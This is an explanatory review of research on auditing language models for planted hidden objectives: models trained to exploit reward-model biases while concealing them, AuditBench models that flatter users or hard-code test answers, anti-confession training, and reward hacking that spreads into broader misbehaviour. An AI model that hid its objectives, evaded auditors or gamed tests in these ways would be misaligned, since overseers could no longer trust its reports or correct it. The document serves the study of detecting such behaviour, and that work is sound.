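Chatbot developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which they train a *reward model* to predict people's ratings of answers, then use its scores as the reward for the chatbot. Reward models make systematic mistakes, and a chatbot with information about these mistakes could learn to exploit them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to do this.

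The researchers first invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there, and marking down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They had a language model write articles, memos and abstracts that presented these biases as the findings of an Oxford study, and continued Haiku's training on these documents. This taught Haiku about the biases but barely changed how it answered. Next, they fine-tuned it on answers that exploited 47 of the biases and used reinforcement learning to reward it for exploiting the same 47. The fine-tuning examples left out every case in which the other five could apply, and the reward ignored those five.

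One of the 47 biases attributed to reward models was that they give extremely low scores to answers that admit to being influenced by such biases. The reinforcement learning also included attempts to make the model confess.

Marks and colleagues say a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it in many settings, including ones absent from its training. A model that had learned 47 separate habits would earn the same reward in training as one that did whatever it believed reward models liked, so they used two tests to tell these apart. In the first, the model exploited the five held-out biases much more often after fine-tuning than before. In the second, they gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a new bias, such as a preference for code blocks, and asked about a different article. The model was more likely to add a pointless code block if the article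 reporting the bias attributed it to reward models than if it attributed it to, say, mathematicians. Haiku showed almost no such difference, either in its original form or after reading the documents.

This is good evidence for the broader objective. When the researchers left out the documents but kept the later training, the model showed much less of this behaviour. So the earlier documents helped determine what the model learned from the same reward.

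### Four teams and one objective

Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. They had to explain why it ended its poems with verses about the poem itself, one of the five held-out biases, and list related behaviours. To succeed, a team had to attribute the behaviour to reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of them.

Two of the teams used *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. For example, it might approximate the activation in the middle of a dessert recipe as three times one feature plus twice another. The features have no labels, so researchers work out what each one means by reading the texts on which it is most active. They might find that one feature responds to recipes and the other to chocolate.

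| Team | Access | How it found the objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A feature active on a sentence about AI misbehaviour | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | A feature active on a list of the model's odd behaviours | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Hints from the model's answers, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
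| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | Over 70 |

All three successful teams solved the problem by finding the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts they received. Team 3 never used its access to the weights. It wrote the opening of the model's answers itself, as a private note about what to avoid mentioning, and let the model continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team found the documents just before it could search for those terms, by searching for "Carlos Mendoza", a name the language model had reused for several invented people.

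Team 4 noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. The team couldn't rule out that someone had directly trained the model to show each oddity. The other teams could have ruled this out from the training data, which contained no examples of the poems. There were only four teams, and they differed in size and background, so their hours are not a fair comparison of the methods.

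### What the activations added

Team 1 looked for features that were active on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." One of these features was most active on the invented documents. Marks and colleagues at first thought the team had uncovered knowledge that the model was hiding. But when they entered the same sentence into a simple search tool that ranks texts by similarity of meaning, one of the invented documents ranked 20th. The tool had no access to the model, so Team 1's success isn't evidence that activations were needed.

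Other results are better evidence. The search tool usually failed when the query was an example of the behaviour, such as a conversation in which the model put chocolate in a recipe, but features related to reward-model bias were often active on such examples. The researchers also examined which features were active on the marker that opens the chatbot's turn, using 100 ordinary questions. Out of a million features, 83 were active on more than 90% of these markers, and two of those concerned reward-model biases. The questions contained nothing that would have led a text search to that subject. However, the researchers thought to look there only after noticing one of these features, and they still needed the training documents to interpret it.

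The model's outputs also contained information about its training. With the private-note trick, 11% of its answers mentioned RLHF or reward models. When it continued an ordinary text about "the assistant", 11.4% of the continuations revealed important information about the biases.

These leaks occurred only because the model concealed its objective imperfectly. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. It replaced the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The model again exploited the held-out biases, while a version trained only to imitate the better answers generalised worse. After more thorough training against confession, the model almost never revealed its objective, even to a questioner who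 already knew it and could write the start of the model's answers.

The researchers still found a clue in the activations, using a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama, which had never processed the invented documents. One feature became active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, added needless decimal places, recommended a film or urged someone to vote. It was also active on the documents about biases. These behaviours have little in common apart from the planted objective, so a shared feature suggests that the model had connected them. But in the original Llama, the same feature mostly responded to chemistry and technology, so an investigator who didn't already know the planted objective might have overlooked it. The researchers didn't run another auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped.

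### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

A test with one model and four teams can't show which methods generally work, so for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the copies flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests, and some pass coding tests by writing the expected answers into their code. Several of the behaviours, such as becoming peppier as a conversation goes on, are closer to habits than goals.

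Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training models on either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by using a method called KTO, which also penalised confessions. Before this second step, models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of tests and models trained on conversations in about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

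The investigator was an agent based on another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation and usually had one extra tool. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing many raw texts | 58.0% |
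| Writing many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Continuing many answers whose opening words are fixed | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools in the table are black-box. They helped only when a second language model generated up to 100 varied inputs at a time. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, its success rate was no higher than with chat alone. The investigator never used raw-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

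These tools probably succeeded partly because they recovered training data. Models trained on documents had learned from raw text, and having them continue raw text worked in more than 80% of runs. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the model wrote messages as a user, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, as many users in its training conversations did. With this hint, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. No white-box tool helped, perhaps because most of them covered only 50 general prompts, which may not have triggered the behaviour.

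White-box tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had only been trained to imitate evasive answers. On models that had undergone KTO, the tools slightly lowered the success rate. The hardest models had learned from conversations and undergone KTO. Across all tools, the investigator's success rate was 22.2% on these models, compared with 51.3% on the easiest.

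Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal useful evidence without helping the investigator. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Adding the honesty direction often made models confess to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same evidence, so the low scores for white-box tools don't establish that activations contain little information.

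### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Developers usually have a copy of a model from before its latest training, which makes it easier to see what changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested agents on 33 fine-tuned models. An agent given the differences between the two versions' activations on unrelated text identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best agent without these differences did so for 39%, even though it could question the models ten times as often.

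The differences seem to come from overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by always predicting words about baking, even after unrelated words. In a test of this explanation, replacing the part of the activations that had shifted with its value from the earlier version of the model made predictions of the fine-tuning texts worse, but improved predictions of ordinary text in two of three models. Overfitting would explain why the subject of the training is so easy to read. The subject doesn't identify the goal, though, because a model trained to give dangerous financial advice and one trained to give sound advice could both end up predicting words about stocks.

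*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares models' weights and outputs rather than their internal activity. One of its methods splits the change in each weight matrix into components and keeps only the largest. The other looks for words whose probability has risen sharply in relative terms. A rise from 0.01% to 1%, for example, stands out as a hundredfold increase even though the model will still rarely produce the word. Both methods did much better than earlier ones on the AuditBench models trained on documents, but the weight method did little better than the baseline on models trained on conversations.

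An investigator who has no earlier version of a model can compare it with a panel of other models. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* looks for activity that can't be explained by features the model shares with such a panel. The researchers planted three objectives, including promoting an imaginary dessert brand and advocating Ptolemy's epicycles. Suppressing the features they found reduced these behaviours from 100% of answers to none. But they searched conversations where the model was already showing the behaviour, so the search wasn't blind.

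Investigators can also test for a behaviour by training the model further. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) adjusts only 3–25% of a model's parameters to produce a suspected behaviour, which emerges more strongly in models that already have it. This distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model they were built on. The method uses something similar to what Ger and Barak found in their networks, where wiring with no effect on current activity can affect later learning. The investigator has to guess the behaviour first, and the method stops working if too many parameters can change.

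### Language models that describe activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made one by inserting activations into a copy of the model, next to a question in English. They trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Depending on the example, the oracle had to say what instructions the other model had received, judge whether a statement was true, or reproduce the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

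The oracles were not trained on activations from fine-tuned models, but they could recover some of what fine-tuning had added. One test used 20 models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. It also matched or beat the best black-box method on two of three kinds of secret.

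An oracle that is wrong about four times in five is useful only if investigators can tell which answers to believe. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) found that asking an oracle for its confidence gave no useful signal. Having it score a list of possible words worked better. An investigator without such a list could ask 20 times and see how often the answers agreed. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that an oracle may fail to mention a concept present in the activations, so if it doesn't mention a goal, that is weak evidence that the goal is absent.

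Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and nobody has a list of a model's real goals. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need known answers. One model turns an activation into a written description, another reconstructs the activation from the description alone, and both are trained to reduce the reconstruction error. In the main experiments, the reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

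This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and they often contain false details. For a text about a dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring words is more likely to be true. The researchers gave the method to an agent investigating the model Marks and colleagues had built. The agent beat the baselines and could find the root cause without the training data, which none of the human teams had managed. The invented documents still influenced this result, because they had taught the model an explicit account of the biases that a description could put into words.

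### Would an ordinary objective be as easy to find?

Most planted behaviours are added to a finished model by briefly training it on a single subject. A goal acquired over months of varied training might leave a fainter trace. The researchers who compared activations before and after fine-tuning found little or no trace of ordinary chat training. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, their agents could no longer reliably name even the subject of the narrow training.

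Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, held the behaviour fixed and varied how they planted it. They used seven methods each to train small models to believe false facts about baking, to prefer Italian food or to bring up submarines in military conversations. They adjusted the training until the versions showed the behaviour about equally often. The behaviour was still much easier to detect in some versions than in others, and no method consistently made it easiest to detect. Mixing in unrelated text made the behaviour harder to detect in some cases and easier in others.

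The most realistic way to plant a behaviour was to alter the data for one stage of the model's original training. In nearly every comparison, behaviours planted this way were among the hardest to find with activation oracles. Oracles also did poorly on models that had learned only from another model's answers, identifying the behaviour 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the direct methods leave a trace of unnatural training text, which a model that learns from ordinary-looking answers doesn't pick up. If so, some successes in finding planted behaviours depend on the style of the training data.

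Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models trained to answer only yes or no according to a secret rule. Some gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. Among 19 other models, the *logit lens*, which shows the words an intermediate activation favours, worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge. So planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool's success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

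In at least one case, activations led researchers back to a training problem that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of the activations, which suggested that the model had fixated on the user's first language being Russian. One user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. The descriptions led them to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. An investigator of an unknown system would also need to reason from activations back to training, but these researchers had the training data to check, and the fault was in the examples rather than the objective.

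### Recovering a reward from probabilities

If a developer fine-tuned a model with reinforcement learning, one can try to calculate the reward itself. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the earlier version of the model. If π₀ is that version, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best possible model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x),

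where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers. DPO is based on this formula.

Suppose the earlier model gave answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80%, and the fine-tuned model gives each half the time. With β = 1, A's reward is higher than B's by log(0.5/0.2) − log(0.5/0.8) ≈ 1.39. The fine-tuned model's equal probabilities don't show this difference on their own, so the calculation also needs the earlier model's probabilities. The formula also assumes that training had finished. If the developer had stopped when A reached 35%, the same calculation would give only 0.77.

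Joselowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models trained to be less toxic. The best recovered reward agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. They also ran into the familiar problem that different rewards can explain the same model. Agreement with human preferences is a useful check, but two rewards could agree on nearly all preference comparisons and still score unusual text differently.

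*Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that one can derive a reward for every single token even from a model that only imitated examples. The idea follows from the formula of Cao and colleagues. In writing, each choice of token leads to a known next state, which is the text so far plus that token. With no discounting and λ = 1, any reward that explains the model's choices has the form

r = log π(token|text) + v(text) − v(text plus token),

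for some value function v. The log-probability of each token is therefore one possible reward, and all the others are shaped versions of it. The paper measures it relative to a baseline model and uses the result to improve the model with reinforcement learning. Yet nobody gave this model a reward in training. The formula yields a reward that would explain its behaviour, which is a different thing from the objective that produced it.

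Such implicit rewards also generalise poorly. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin and colleagues compared them with ordinary reward models, which calculate a score from the hidden activations. Both kinds can start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons. The implicit rewards relied more on the words in an answer and did worse when the wording changed. An implicit reward is calculated from the probability of an exact sequence of words, so two answers with the same meaning can get quite different rewards. Predicting a model's behaviour in new situations requires a reward that depends on meaning.

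### The same answers, different dispositions

Knowing the training answers isn't enough to predict what a model will learn from them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included an instruction to speak Spanish, and they removed that instruction after training, the model used capitals but mostly answered in English. The loss function and the training answers were the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. Similar instructions also reduced how much misbehaviour spread to other situations when models were trained on harmful examples.

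Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so there is less pressure on the model to change in general. Suppose a model has a 1% probability of beginning an answer in Spanish, and the instruction raises this to 95%. The loss for beginning in Spanish, which is the negative logarithm of the probability, falls from 4.6 to 0.05 before any training. Gradient descent then has little loss left to reduce for Spanish, while writing in capitals remains as surprising as before.

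The effect also occurs when models are trained with rewards. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on programming tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. When the researchers stated in the prompt that cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated almost every time and earned the reward, but they misbehaved far less in other situations.

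An investigator who has the reward function and a record of which answers earned reward could therefore predict the wrong disposition by overlooking one line in the prompts. Inferring what was rewarded from how the model behaves can also go wrong, because a model that behaves well outside its programming tasks may have earned thousands of rewards for cheating on them.
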